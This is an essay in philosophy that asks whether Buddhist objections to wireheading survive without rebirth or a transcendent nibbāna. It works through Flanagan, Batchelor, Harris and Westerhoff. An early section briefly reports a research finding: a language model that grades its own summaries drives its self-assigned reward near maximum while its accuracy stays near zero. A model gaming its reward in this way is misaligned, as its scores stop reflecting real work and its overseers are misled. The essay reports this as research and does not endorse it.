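# Do Buddhist objections to wireheading survive without rebirth and a transcendent nibbāna?

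## What is wireheading, and what does secular Buddhism leave out?

Wireheading means producing pleasure or reward directly, for instance by stimulating the brain, instead of through the activities that normally bring it. Suppose an engineer offers a Buddhist woman a wireheading device that will keep her in bliss until she dies. Buddhism has long taught that pleasure, however intense or lasting, is not liberation. But she expects no next life and doesn't believe in any reality beyond the ordinary world of causes and effects. The engineer asks why she should refuse.

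A traditional Buddhist can object to wireheading that the bliss stops at death, that the craving behind it leads to another birth, and that the user has passed up nibbāna, which could never end. These objections draw on beliefs that two groups of modern Buddhists do without. Secular Buddhists practise for this life and do not rely on rebirth or a transcendent goal. Naturalized Buddhists, most of them philosophers, restate Buddhist claims to fit the sciences. The question is how much of the traditional objection these groups can still use, and whether what remains is more than a preference for an authentic life.

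### Wireheading in brains and in machines

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported experiments on rats with electrodes in their brains. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) traces the term "wireheading" to this work, in which the rats stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected natural rewards like food. But the word itself seems to come from a 1969 science fiction story by Larry Niven.

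AI researchers borrowed the term for systems that learn from a numerical reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) quotes Everitt and Hutter's description of learning agents "incentivised to shortcut the reward sensor for maximum reward". Africa and Ting treat this as a special case of reward hacking. A system hacks its reward when it scores well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted the measure to capture. A wireheading system does this by interfering with the measurement itself. In one of Africa and Ting's experiments, a language model graded its own summaries and received the grades as its reward. The reward climbed to about 0.95 out of 1 while accuracy stayed near 0.05.

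The model in that experiment need not feel anything. In both the human and the machine case, a signal no longer tracks what it normally tracks, but the Buddhist objection is primarily about creatures that have feelings, so the human case has to come first.

### The Buddhist vocabulary

Translators usually render the Pali word *dukkha* as "suffering" or "unsatisfactoriness". The tradition divides dukkha into three kinds, ranging from plain pain to the instability of everything that depends on conditions. In his first discourse, which Batchelor (2012) translates and discusses in *A Secular Buddhism*, the Buddha says that dukkha includes birth, ageing, sickness, death and separation from what one holds dear.

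*Feeling* (vedanā) here means only the pleasant, painful or neutral tone of an experience, which is distinct from both emotion and wanting. A bliss device acts first on feeling in this sense.

*Craving* (taṇhā) is the thirst for an experience to come, continue or stop, and Buddhists regard it as the cause of dukkha. It typically follows feeling, because we want to have what is pleasant and get rid of what is unpleasant. But feeling can occur without craving. Batchelor describes mindfulness training as teaching people to notice the reaction as it starts, so that they no longer have to act on it.

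*Rebirth* is the doctrine that death leads to another birth, in better or worse conditions depending on one's past deeds (kamma). Buddhists also teach no-self, the claim that a person is a changing series of physical and mental events with no enduring owner, so no soul passes from one life to the next. Craving causes the series to continue after death.

*Nibbāna* is the end of craving and dukkha. Traditional Buddhists add that it ends rebirth, and that it is the only reality that conditions do not produce, so nothing can make it pass away. "The unconditioned" is a name for nibbāna in this last sense.

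### Two beliefs to subtract

Secular Buddhists usually reject both rebirth and the unconditioned, but a Buddhist can reject either and keep the other. Someone may believe that death is the end and still hold that a meditator can, in this life, come to know something that no cause produced. Someone else may accept rebirth and take nibbāna to be only the stopping of the process, as when a fire goes out.

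Rebirth and the unconditioned support different objections to the engineer. If there is rebirth, using the device has bad consequences after death. If there is no next life, a user who dies in bliss never suffers them. The unconditioned is a better alternative to the device, and even a lifetime of bliss looks poor beside it because that bliss depends on a body and a power supply. Without the unconditioned, the woman is comparing one conditioned state with others, and it is no longer obvious that bliss is worse.

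Dropping rebirth also affects what the remaining teachings mean. Batchelor observes that many contemporary teachers explain "craving is the origin of suffering" psychologically. On their reading, craving does not cause old age or the injuries of someone run over by a truck, but we add mental anguish to the pain by wishing that these things were not happening. Batchelor grants that people do this, but he denies that it is what the first discourse means, since the discourse counts birth, ageing and death themselves as dukkha. He argues that the text as it stands supports only the traditional reading, on which craving leads to deeds, deeds lead to being born, and whoever is born grows old and dies. A Buddhist who gives up rebirth therefore has to explain what the claim about craving now means, and much of the argument about wireheading depends on her explanation.

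### What Flanagan drops and what he keeps

The best-known list of what secular Buddhism leaves out comes from *The Bodhisattva's Brain* (2011) by Owen Flanagan, a philosopher at Duke University. The Secular Buddhist Network's *Owen Flanagan on the core elements of a naturalistic Buddhism* (2020) quotes it. The list includes rebirth, a kammic system that guarantees justice in the end, nibbāna, bodhisattvas (beings on the way to awakening for the sake of all) who fly on lotus leaves, Buddha worlds, nonphysical states of mind, deities, heavens and hells, oracles, and lamas who are reincarnations of earlier lamas.

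Most of these omissions don't affect the woman's case against a bliss device. Apart from rebirth, kamma and nibbāna, the one that matters is nonphysical states of mind. In his replies to critics, also titled *The Bodhisattva's Brain*, Flanagan holds that every mental state is a bodily state, because this best explains what the sciences have found. He therefore cannot tell the engineer that a machine wired to the brain would leave the real mind untouched. On his view, a machine could in principle bring about whatever goes on in a contented or even a wise person's head. But he could still base an objection on his view that flourishing lies partly outside the head, in worthy aims and good relations with others.

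Flanagan rejects rebirth because he finds it implausible. He quotes with approval the philosopher Charles Goodman, who asks whether a physical signal carries the information from the dying person to the embryo and, if so, why nobody has detected it, how it finds the right embryo, and how a fertilized egg stores it all. Goodman argues that rebirth without a self is consistent but very unlikely, and Flanagan agrees. Flanagan had also proposed a "tame" version of kamma, which covers only people's actions and the results that ordinarily flow from them. Goodman replied that this notion is too thin to count as kamma, and Flanagan says he is inclined to accept this. Whether or not it counts as kamma, the tame version has no consequences for a person after death.

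Flanagan still keeps a metaphysics, an epistemology and an ethics. In *Can a Naturalistic Buddhism Make You Happy?*, he describes a metaphysics of events, in which there are no things, only a great unfolding without beginning, and the self is one of the impermanent events in it. His epistemology is empiricist and puts experience first, then reason, and last the scriptures, as fallible records of earlier experience. His ethics derives goodness from compassion and lovingkindness towards oneself and all other sentient beings. In a review of *The Bodhisattva's Brain*, Coseru highlights the Buddhist claim that these three are logically connected, so that seeing the impermanence of the self is related to becoming kind. Although he accepts no-self, Flanagan thinks that living human beings are persons of a soulless, biological sort, so there is still someone for the device to benefit or harm.

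In a review of Flanagan's *The Bodhisattva's Brain*, Tanaka (2013) finds it unclear what would remain of Buddhism without nibbāna. Tanaka points to Dōgen, a thirteenth-century Japanese Zen Buddhist who kept both nibbāna and rebirth but reconceived them as matters of living here and now. On Tanaka's reading, Dōgen's account involves no supernatural metaphysics. Tanaka objects that Flanagan takes sides in an old Buddhist dispute over what the Buddha meant while claiming to stay out of it.

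That seems fair, and it also shows that the list is ambiguous. "No nibbāna" might mean that there is no unconditioned reality, or that craving never ends for anyone. A naturalist has good reason to assert only the first. The idea that craving might end in a human nervous system contradicts no science, so a secular Buddhist can still aim for it. Unfortunately, an engineer might also offer to produce that state with technology.

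### Batchelor's programme, and the agnostics

Stephen Batchelor also dispenses with rebirth and with what Jackson, reviewing Batchelor's *After Buddhism*, calls "any hint of the transcendent". Flanagan decides what to drop by asking which doctrines a scientifically informed person can believe, whereas Batchelor would like people to stop treating the core teachings as things to believe.

Batchelor compares the traditional schools to programs that all run on one operating system, the ancient Indian project of escape from rebirth, and proposes to rewrite the system itself. He relies partly on the philologist K. R. Norman, who argued on grammatical grounds that the earliest form of the first discourse did not contain the expression "noble truth". Batchelor turns the four noble truths into four tasks: to know dukkha fully, to let go of the craving that arises in reaction to it, to experience the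 moments when that craving ceases, and to cultivate the eightfold path, the Buddhist training in outlook, conduct and meditation. It then doesn't matter to him whether "craving is the origin of suffering" is true, or whether such a life leads to "a final goal" called nibbāna. He considers the inner freedom not to react, which mindfulness practice can open up, to be already a taste of nibbāna in a more modest sense. One of his students, whom he calls Jane, took a mindfulness course for the pain of severe burn scars; the pain stayed, but her distress about it fell dramatically.

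The Secular Buddhist Network's *Stephen Batchelor's ten theses of secular dharma* (2019) begins his programme with a commitment to practise "for the sake of this world alone". Batchelor disagrees with Flanagan about the mind. According to the Network, he thinks a purely physical account misses the subjective and interpretive side of experience. But he faces a different objection, because he wants readers to ask of a Buddhist text "does this work?", and the engineer will say that the device works very well. To answer, Batchelor has to appeal to the purpose of the practice, which for him is a way of life no longer driven by craving.

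Some Buddhists stop short of denying rebirth, as Batchelor himself once did. The Buddhist magazine Tricycle quotes his 1992 case for agnosticism, in which he argued that the Buddha's main concern was whether one can live so as to transcend suffering, whatever happens after death. Tricycle also quotes a later passage in which he wrote "I reject karma and rebirth", partly because he finds them unintelligible. Roger Jackson, a scholar who has written a history of the doctrine, says in an extract in Tricycle that he does not know whether rebirth is real. Tricycle's *A Case for ‘As-If Agnosticism’ as an Approach to Rebirth* presents a position from his book for people who find the traditional arguments for rebirth weak but do not reject it outright.

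For the woman with the engineer at her door, the difference between agnosticism and disbelief about rebirth matters. An agnostic who gives rebirth even a small chance can turn the device down as a precaution, as people insure a house that will probably never burn. I would not call that a bad reason, but it still depends on the possibility of rebirth. The woman gives rebirth no chance at all, so she needs another reason to refuse.

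### Three devices and a test

"A device that gives bliss" is too vague to argue about, because objections that work against one such device fail against another. Three versions are enough to show which objections apply to which devices.

*Ordinary stimulation* gives intense pleasure that wears off and leaves the user wanting more. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself for someone and only pain is bad in itself, will also be wary of it because of the hours between sessions.

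*Permanent stimulation* gives the user undiminished pleasure until death, while she still craves it. She can crave a pleasure she never lacks because craving includes the thirst for an experience to continue, so she would panic if somebody tried to unplug the device.

*Craving-free stimulation* is permanent stimulation that also removes craving and aversion. The user would not mind seeing the hand move towards the plug. This is the hard case because the device removes what Buddhists consider the cause of dukkha, without years of meditation. The second and third devices are hypothetical, and the argument doesn't depend on whether anyone can build them.

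An objection to these devices counts as principled if it meets three conditions. The first is that it must not rely on a premise that the objector has dropped. "You will suffer for it in your next life" plainly fails this condition. An objection about missing out on liberation also fails, though less obviously, if it tacitly assumes an unconditioned nibbāna.

An objection to wireheading must also do more than report what someone happens to prefer. In *Peanut Butter*, a blog interview by Jacob, the interviewee, who meditates for about half an hour a day and thinks that Buddhists are right about suffering and desire, calls authentic Buddhism "basically a guide to wireheading". (In the LessWrong discussion of *Peanut Butter*, a Zen practitioner objected that this fits some forms of Buddhism at best.) Jacob suggests that wireheading could be far better than a monk's steady calm, with a permanent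 baseline as high as Jacob's own present peaks. The interviewee would still decline it, because "Being really happy all the time just isn't that appealing to me." This gives someone who does find it appealing no reason to reconsider. The common reaction to Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment about a perfect simulated life, may also report only a preference. The interviewee adds that the answer might be different "if everything was fine in the world". This remark is more promising, because someone with other tastes could share the concern about the state of the world.

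Finally, the objection should address all three devices. "It will wear off" applies only to ordinary stimulation. The objection doesn't have to rule out every device. A Buddhist may conclude that craving-free stimulation is acceptable, or even that it is what she was seeking all along, as long as her reasons for rejecting the other two also explain why she accepts this one.

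## Why does traditional Buddhism reject lasting pleasure as a goal?

Early Buddhists knew nothing of electrodes, but they had heavens to think about, where the pleasures are finer than any on earth. They considered even heaven a poor goal. Their reasons lie scattered over discourses, poems and commentaries from many centuries, and together they make an argument with nine premises:

1. Every pleasure ends, and its end hurts a person who craves it.
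2. People have to earn, guard and fight over the things that please them.
3. While a pleasure lasts, it feeds craving and does not satisfy it.
4. A mind governed by craving and ignorance is never safe from pain, even when it feels fine.
5. Whatever arises from conditions can pass away, and is unsatisfactory for that reason alone.
6. Craving leads to another birth, so a life of bliss ends in another round of ageing, sickness and death.
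7. The bliss of heaven comes from past good deeds and stops when their effect runs out.
8. A person can live without craving, and is then better off than someone who enjoys pleasure and craves it.
9. There is an end of dukkha that is better than any bliss and never passes away.

A traditional Buddhist concludes that we should aim to end craving, and that no amount of pleasure is a substitute. None of the nine premises is that pleasure is bad in itself.

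### More pleasure than a king

The Buddha claimed to have more pleasure than a king. In the *Cūḷadukkhakkhandha Sutta* (translated by the monks Ñāṇamoli and Bodhi, copied online at dhamma.gift), he meets some Jain ascetics who refuse to sit down, hoping that the pain will wear away their past misdeeds. They tell him that people gain pleasure only through pain, because otherwise King Bimbisāra of Magadha would gain it, since he lives more pleasantly than the Buddha. The Buddha asks whether the king can stay still and silent for seven days and nights, feeling nothing but pleasure. They admit that the king couldn't do it for even one, and the Buddha replies that he himself can do it for seven.

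By that measure a person on permanent stimulation would beat them both, so the Buddha's boast gives nobody a reason to refuse the device.

Scholars disagree about which pleasure the Buddha was comparing with the king's. Framarin and Harris (2021), in *Pleasure, Desire, and Welfare in Buddhist and Hindu Texts*, take it to be the pleasure and joy of deep concentration, which doesn't stimulate craving as sensual pleasure does. An old commentary cited by Ñāṇamoli and Bodhi identifies it with an attainment open only to the fully awakened. The notes to *The Lesser Mass of Stress*, another translation of the same discourse, identify it with a meditative state in which perception and feeling have ceased. They add that some experience falls outside the five "aggregates", the physical and mental processes that make up an ordinary person. If so, the Buddha was comparing the king's pleasures with something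 that isn't a feeling. But earlier in the discourse he talks about the "rapture and pleasure" of meditation, so Framarin and Harris's reading seems more natural, and it involves nothing transcendent.

Awakened people also keep their everyday pleasures. Stephen Harris (2014) explains this with an apple in *Suffering and the Shape of Well-Being in Buddhist Ethics*. Seeing the apple produces a pleasant feeling. An ordinary person then mistakes a stream of passing colours, smells and tastes for a lasting thing that could satisfy a lasting self. This mistake, which Buddhists call ignorance, leads to craving for the apple and then to clinging, the stronger state in which one goes after what one craves. An awakened person enjoys the same apple without craving it. Awakened people feel pain as well. The early scriptures describe the Buddha falling ill and getting a splinter in his foot.

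### Three kinds of dukkha

The Buddha names three kinds of dukkha in the *Dukkhata Sutta*, a short discourse translated on Access to Insight. His disciple Sāriputta gives the same list in dhamma.gift's *Saṁyutta Nikāya*. Neither explains the list. Harris works from explanations by later commentators.

*Plain pain* (dukkha-dukkhatā) covers a stubbed toe, and also grief, frustration and embarrassment.

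*The suffering of change* (vipariṇāma-dukkhatā) is the kind of suffering associated with pleasure. Harris quotes a commentary by the Indian philosopher Vasubandhu, which describes a pleasant sensation as "agreeable when it arises, agreeable when it lasts, but suffering in its change". A person who craves the sensation suffers when it stops.

*The suffering of being conditioned* (saṅkhāra-dukkhatā) is harder to grasp because it applies to everything that depends on causes, including feelings that neither please nor hurt. Harris argues that even these neutral feelings are dukkha because the whole system they belong to is faulty. A mind that runs on craving and ignorance is unstable, and pain may replace whatever it feels now, through too many causes for anyone to trace or control. He compares this to working for a company that keeps threatening to fire you. Whatever happens in such a mind also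 helps to cause later suffering. Someone who understands this is less afraid of any particular loss than uneasy about being in saṃsāra (the round of birth and death) at all.

He illustrates all three kinds with a friend who won't leave an abusive partner. One can remind the friend how bad the abuse was (plain pain), or point out that the good times always give way to more of it (the suffering of change). If the friend answers that the good times still outweigh the bad, one can reply that nobody really enjoys an evening spent waiting for the next blow (the third kind). On this view, good things can even make matters worse. A high salary in a miserable job is bad for a person if it keeps them from leaving, and a Buddhist could describe the bliss of permanent stimulation in the same way.

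Explanations of this third kind of dukkha rely on different beliefs. A note to Sāriputta's list at dhamma.gift, which summarises a classic Theravāda manual, gives only one reason, that conditioned things are "oppressed by rise and fall". Maurice Walshe, who translated the Buddha's list for Access to Insight, adds that there can be no final satisfaction while the "Wheel of Life" keeps turning, which introduces rebirth. Harris emphasises craving and ignorance, and therefore holds that awakened people are free of conditioned suffering.

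The Buddha seems to have meant something broader. In Access to Insight's *Rahogata Sutta*, a monk wonders how the Buddha can teach both that some feelings are pleasant and that "whatever is felt is within suffering". The Buddha explains that he said the second because all conditioned phenomena are impermanent. In Access to Insight's *Anicca Sutta*, he calls pleasant, painful and neutral feelings all "compounded" and "dependently arisen". Taken literally, his claim covers an awakened person's enjoyment of an apple, since that passes too.

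Premise 4 is that a mind governed by craving and ignorance is never safe, while premise 5 is that anything with causes is unsatisfactory, whoever experiences it. Stimulation that removed both craving and ignorance might escape premise 4, but premise 5 would still apply because the bliss would have causes.

### Fading beauty and itching sores

Harris also sorts the drawbacks of pleasure by their source. Some come from the objects of pleasure, which fade, break or attract thieves. Others come from the person who craves those objects, and would remain even if the objects were perfect. He finds both kinds in a biography of the Buddha by Aśvaghoṣa, a poet of the second century CE.

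Early in the poem *The Buddha-carita of Aśvaghoṣa*, the future Buddha is a prince who has just realised that everything passes. His father, the king, wants to keep him at court and provides a roomful of courtesans. The prince turns away from them, but he says that he doesn't despise the objects of the senses and would delight in them too if old age, disease and death did not exist. When he later asks leave to become an ascetic, he offers to stay if the king can guarantee that he will never die, fall ill, grow old or meet with misfortune. The king can't, but an engineer could at least try to meet conditions of this sort.

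In the same discourse where he tells of the Jains, the Buddha gives his cousin Mahānāma a longer list of such drawbacks. To afford their pleasures, people work through heat, cold and mosquitoes. Some get nothing for it and weep. Others succeed and then worry about kings, thieves, fires, floods and hateful heirs. People quarrel with their own parents and children over pleasures, go to war for them, and commit crimes for which kings have them tortured. The last danger is that people who misbehave for the sake of pleasure go to hell after death. According to a note on Dhamma.gift, the Buddha assigns only this one to "the life to come" and calls the others "visible here and now". Someone who drops rebirth can therefore keep seven of the eight dangers.

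Harris adds the story of Bhaddiya, a former king whose fellow monks overhear him repeating "what bliss, what bliss" as he meditates. They suspect that he is daydreaming about his old riches. Bhaddiya explains that as a king he lived in constant fear of losing his wealth, despite his guards, and that he is at ease only now. But as Harris observes, the story leaves open the possibility that he would have slept soundly if invincible magical golems had protected his treasure. Bhaddiya is therefore objecting to the risk of loss, and not yet to pleasure in a person who craves it.

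That complaint comes later in the poem, when the prince has become an ascetic. In the English translation in Ancient Buddhist Texts' *Book XI*, he says that pleasures no more satisfy a thirsty person than fuel satisfies a fire, and that the victims of pleasure find no happiness even in heaven. More pleasure doesn't help, because it strengthens the craving. When he was younger, the prince had objected to the courtesans because their beauty would fade. Harris remarks that, by the logic of the later passage, women whose beauty never faded would be the worst torment for someone who still craves.

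In *To Māgaṇḍiya*, the Buddha responds to a wanderer who has accused him of destroying growth by comparing people who indulge in sensual pleasures to a leper who picks at his scabs and sears his sores over glowing embers. This makes the sores fouler, but the leper gets a little enjoyment from it because they itch. The Buddha says that craving for sensual pleasures likewise grows as people indulge it. He challenges the wanderer, Māgaṇḍiya, to name a king or minister who enjoyed such pleasures without giving up craving and was still free from thirst, and Māgaṇḍiya has never heard of one.

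The Buddha also imagines that a doctor cures the leper and two strong men then drag him back to the embers. The man would twist to get away, because the fire hurts. Māgaṇḍiya agrees that the fire was just as painful before, when the disease had impaired the leper's senses and he mistook it for something pleasant. The comparison implies that sensual pleasures are painful all along, which is a much bolder claim than the one about craving, since anyone can check whether people want more after they indulge. If the bolder claim is true, people can be wrong about how their own experience feels, and a user's report that the device feels wonderful would not prove that it does.

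In 2014, Harris took the image to mean that the leper's pleasure is itself a kind of suffering. He rejects the reading that the scratching is good in itself but outweighed by the infection. In 2021, Framarin and Harris proposed two ways a hedonist could accept the Buddhist criticisms of pleasure. The first is to count only some pleasures as good, such as those of meditation or generous action. The second is to count all pleasures as good in themselves but avoid many of them because the craving they stir up does more harm than the pleasure does good. They conclude that many Buddhist texts are compatible with hedonism but not committed to it. Harris's earlier reading of the leper fits only the first proposal. Under the second, there would be nothing wrong with bliss that stirred up no craving and had no other bad effects.

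Harris argues that the examples of the fading courtesans and the itching sores have a common root in craving, which arises when people mistake passing things for lasting ones. They therefore always crave something that the world doesn't contain. In everyday life they discover this when the beauty fades. But Buddhist philosophers also analyse experience into events that vanish almost as soon as they occur, and on that analysis the craving is frustrated even while the pleasure continues. The sensualist is then faintly dissatisfied throughout and openly miserable at the end. This leaves open whether the faint dissatisfaction would be enough to condemn a pleasure that never stopped.

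### Heaven and the next birth

The Buddha accepts that heaven is pleasant. He tells Māgaṇḍiya about a rich man who behaves well, dies, and is reborn in a heavenly grove, surrounded by nymphs. Māgaṇḍiya agrees that this man wouldn't envy anyone's human pleasures, because heavenly ones are better. The Buddha doesn't want heavenly pleasures because he has found a delight "surpassing even heavenly bliss".

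He also has two objections to heaven, both of which depend on rebirth. The first is that heavenly bliss has causes that run out. In *Canto 14* of Aśvaghoṣa's life of the Buddha, the Buddha surveys the universe on his way to awakening and sees that people who did good are in heaven and people who did evil are in a bad place. Heaven is thus the effect of a limited stock of good deeds. On the traditional account, when that effect is used up, the god dies and is reborn, perhaps somewhere much worse. A bliss device also depends on causes that can fail, such as a charged battery, but that kind of failure can be explained without past lives.

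The second objection is that another birth is bad wherever it happens. In *Canto 16* of his other long poem, about the monk Nanda, Aśvaghoṣa compares birth to poisoned food, which is harmful however good the food is. In *Canto 11*, titled "Negation of Heaven", the monk Ānanda insists that nobody who thirsts after desires can find peace.

Pleasure can lead to a further birth in two ways. In the talk to Mahānāma, people do wrong to get their pleasures, and the wrongdoing sends them to hell. Someone on a bliss device who does no wrong to get her pleasure would seem to be safe from that. But the Buddha tells Māgaṇḍiya that clinging by itself leads to "becoming", the process that brings about a new life, and so to birth, ageing and death. This would happen even to the blameless user, because she still clings to the bliss. To extend the argument to craving-free stimulation, a traditional Buddhist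 would have to show that the device leaves some clinging or ignorance behind.

### Something better to have

The Buddha recognized that knowing a pleasure's drawbacks is rarely enough to make someone give it up. Mahānāma has understood for years that greed defiles the mind, and asks why it still takes hold of him. The Buddha answers that even a disciple who clearly sees how much suffering sensual pleasures bring may still be attracted to them until he attains a pleasure that doesn't depend on the senses, or something more peaceful. He adds that this was true of himself before his awakening. According to the translators' notes at dhamma.gift, this pleasure belongs to the first two jhānas, which are stages of meditative absorption, and the more peaceful states are the higher jhānas.

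Part of the better alternative is available before death. A person can enter absorption, and the Buddha tells Māgaṇḍiya that he now lives "free from thirst", with his mind at peace. A Buddhist can believe this without accepting rebirth or the unconditioned. But absorption ends when the meditator gets up, and even lifelong peace of mind ends at death, as the bliss of permanent stimulation does.

The tradition promises a happiness that does not perish. In Ancient Buddhist Texts' *Book V*, an ascetic tells the young prince that, in a world where everything perishes, he is looking for a "happy indestructible abode". The Buddha makes a similar promise to Māgaṇḍiya in a verse that calls nibbāna "the foremost ease" and speaks of a path to "the deathless". Māgaṇḍiya knows the verse. He rubs his limbs and says he already has what it describes, because he is healthy and happy and nothing afflicts him.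 A person on a bliss device could say the same. The Buddha compares him to a man blind from birth who proudly wears an oily rag because he was told it was a clean white cloth. If the man gained his sight, he would throw the rag away. Likewise, if Māgaṇḍiya could see nibbāna, he would realise that what he had been clinging to leads only to more birth and death.

Rebirth explains why it matters that nibbāna is lasting. If suffering would otherwise continue through life after life, an end with no further birth is worth a great deal. If there is only one life, everybody's suffering stops at death, with or without nibbāna. The belief that nibbāna is an unconditioned reality helps explain how it can be better than any bliss. Framarin and Harris note that many texts describe nibbāna as the highest happiness, which seems to contradict the claim that all feeling, including pleasant feeling, has ceased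 in someone who attains final nibbāna. A verse in *Saṁyutta Nikāya 36*, a collection of discourses on feeling, likewise calls a monk "hungerless and fully quenched" once his feelings have ended. A Buddhist who believes in an unconditioned reality can answer that its happiness is of a different kind from feeling. A Buddhist who thinks that nibbāna is only the stopping of a process can set only the absence of suffering against a lifetime of bliss.

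### What each premise needs

In the table, a premise depends on a belief if, without that belief, it would be false or would no longer count against a bliss device. Secular and naturalized Buddhists can use a premise marked "Neither", but they still have to show that it is true and that it applies to the device.

| Premise | Needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every pleasure ends, and its end hurts a person who craves it | Neither | The loss and the hurt can both happen within one life |
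| 2. People have to earn, guard and fight over what pleases them | Neither | The Buddha himself calls these dangers "visible here and now" |
| 3. Pleasure feeds craving and does not satisfy it | Neither | This is a claim about how living people react to pleasure |
| 4. A mind governed by craving and ignorance is never safe from pain | Neither | The pain can come later in the same life, though rebirth would multiply it |
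| 5. Whatever arises from conditions is unsatisfactory | The unconditioned, on the face of it | If every alternative is conditioned too, they all share the device's fault |
| 6. Bliss ends in another birth | Rebirth | Without rebirth, bliss that lasts until death has no sequel |
| 7. The karmic causes of heavenly bliss run out | Rebirth | The good deeds belong to an earlier life |
| 8. A person can live without craving, and is then better off | Neither | The Buddha claims this freedom during his own lifetime |
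| 9. A better and lasting end of dukkha exists | Both | Rebirth makes a lasting end worth seeking; the unconditioned makes it better than any bliss |

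## Without rebirth, why not end suffering by the quickest means?

Jan Westerhoff (2017), in *Buddhism without Reincarnation?*, argues that Buddhists who give up rebirth undermine their reason to practise. Someone who wants only to end suffering and thinks the mind dies with the body seems to have no reason to train for years, since death would achieve the same thing. Westerhoff assumes that Buddhists will reject suicide, as they should, and infers that they must give up one of the beliefs that led to that conclusion.

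### Westerhoff's argument

Amod Lele, in *In defence of Buddhism without rebirth*, quotes the central passage of Westerhoff's chapter. Lele is a Buddhist who doesn't believe in rebirth, so he has to answer it. In steps, the argument is:

1. The central goal of the Buddhist path is the "complete and permanent eradication of suffering".
2. The mind depends on the body, and nothing of it continues after the body decays.
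3. A person is only a complex of physical and mental processes (the five aggregates), so death destroys the whole person for good.
4. Death therefore brings that person's suffering to a complete and permanent end.
5. So nobody needs the Buddhist training in ethics, meditation and wisdom to reach the goal.

Traditional Buddhists reject step 2. If another life follows, death by itself does not end suffering, and only the training does. Westerhoff concludes that a Buddhist has to keep rebirth.

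Davis (2017), in the *Introduction* to the volume that contains Westerhoff's chapter, says that Westerhoff mainly targets the approach of Flanagan and similar philosophers. Davis thinks the objection has particular force against consequentialists such as Charles Goodman, who judge actions by their results. If less suffering is the only result that counts, a consequentialist can't also value the way a person gets there. The objection seems weaker against Flanagan, since he wants people to flourish and not merely to stop suffering.

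Westerhoff proposes that Buddhists start from the traditional account of rebirth and kamma and look for compatible theories of mind in current science and philosophy. Lele compares this to creation science. He expects it to become what the philosopher Imre Lakatos called a degenerating research programme, which predicts nothing new and accumulates anomalies. The best evidence for rebirth that Lele knows of is Ian Stevenson's collection of cases, which Stevenson himself called only "suggestive of reincarnation". Lele would rather find an answer to Westerhoff than base a whole view of life on those cases. But in *Śāntideva's passages on enemies and their context* (2020), he still calls the problem the most important difficulty in removing rebirth from the thought of Śāntideva, a major Indian Buddhist moral philosopher.

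### The engineer's version

The engineer with the bliss device can adapt Westerhoff's quoted argument, although neither it nor Lele's reply is about wireheading. In the adapted version, the goal is to end suffering. The mind dies with the body, so the woman only has to worry about suffering in this life. Permanent stimulation removes felt pain from the rest of her life. So, as far as felt pain goes, the device reaches the goal without any training.

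The engineer's case is stronger in one way than the one Westerhoff describes, because nobody has to die. The user keeps her pleasure, and anyone who values pleasure at all will rank the device far above death. But the case is also weaker, because the device ends less suffering than death would. Death stops all the processes that make up a person, and with them every kind of dukkha. The device stops plain pain, but the user still craves and her body can still fail. The user can object that felt pain is only part of suffering.

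This objection can weaken her own position. If she says that everything conditioned is suffering, then meditation can't end her suffering any more than the device can, no living person is free of it, and Westerhoff's argument is stronger than before. If she says instead that suffering is whatever happens in a mind ruled by craving, which is roughly how Harris understands conditioned suffering, then an awakened person can be free of it while alive, but a user of permanent stimulation can't. This gives her a reason to refuse permanent stimulation, though not yet craving-free stimulation. It still doesn't answer Westerhoff, because the dead don't crave either. To answer him, she also needs a reason to value something besides the absence of suffering.

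### Flawed lives can be good

A monk once told Calvin Baker that Buddhism without belief in rebirth is "nihilism with a happy face". In *Is Buddhism without rebirth 'nihilism with a happy face'?*, Baker thinks this remark and Westerhoff's argument raise the same worry, that if life is suffering and there are no future lives to prepare for, there is no reason to carry on. He replies that Buddhists don't have to believe that life is bad overall.

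Baker asks us to imagine someone walking beside a lake who sees sunlight break through the clouds and feels grateful to be alive. According to Buddhists, this experience contains dukkha. The walker may faintly want the colours to be brighter, can't make the view last, and will eventually lose everything she loves. Baker accepts all this but denies that it makes the experience bad on balance, just as one typo doesn't stop a book from being a masterpiece. To show that the walk is bad, a Buddhist would have to argue either that nothing about it is good or that no good in it could outweigh the dukkha, and Baker finds both claims implausible.

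Baker also considers a weaker pessimism, on which single moments can be good but dukkha always outweighs the good over a whole unawakened life. He is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that total human welfare has been negative so far. But if some experiences are good on balance, the right causes could produce a life with enough of them to outweigh the dukkha. His example is the gods in the traditional heavens, whose lives are good until they end.

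This shows that a Buddhist who doesn't believe in rebirth can still have reasons to live. But it doesn't fully answer Westerhoff's argument, which starts from a claim about the goal of Buddhist practice, not from a claim that life is bad. A person could agree that the walk was lovely and still think that only the end of suffering is worth aiming at. Baker's reasoning helps only if the good things in life also count as reasons for action.

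Baker's method of weighing also helps the engineer. Baker lists pleasure and a sense of meaning among the features that make an experience good. A lifetime on permanent stimulation would have a great deal of pleasure in it, and its dukkha might be no worse than the walker's, so it could easily count as a very good life. The engineer can cite the gods as well.

### More to life than ending suffering

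Lele's main answer to Westerhoff is that other things are worth wanting besides the end of suffering. In *Beyond the removal of suffering*, he recalls hearing about Indian renouncers when he was six and declaring that "if you free yourself from sorrow, you also free yourself from joy." He later chose marriage over a monastery. He rejects the view, found in Śāntideva and the Pali discourses, that household life is second best and suitable for people too weak for the monastic path.

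Lele borrows an argument that Alasdair MacIntyre made against John Stuart Mill. Mill could reasonably say that happiness is desirable because people desire it, but that doesn't show that happiness is the *only* desirable thing. Similarly, Śāntideva may be right that nobody disputes that suffering should be prevented, but many people dispute that preventing it comes before everything else. Lele thinks one can admit that something is impermanent and unsatisfactory and still say it is worth having.

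This removes the first step of Westerhoff's argument if "central goal" means "only goal", as it seems it must for the rest to follow. Westerhoff has a reply in a footnote that Lele quotes, where he doubts whether people who give nibbāna a new meaning are still talking about a naturalized Buddhism or just about "a kind of naturalism". Lele answers that this doubt needs an argument, and that Buddhists have seldom been only Buddhists. Thai monks, for example, worship among murals of the Rāmāyana, an epic that is unlikely to be there only to help end suffering.

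Evan Thompson makes a similar argument against Lele in *Clarifying Why I Am Not a Buddhist* (2020). He does not object to using Buddhist ideas to help people flourish, but he asks what is distinctively Buddhist about the result. Stoics also distrust anger, and every virtue ethicist thinks virtue helps people live well. He thinks Buddhists who redefine liberation as well-being make Buddhism comfortable and lose its challenge to the search for happiness.

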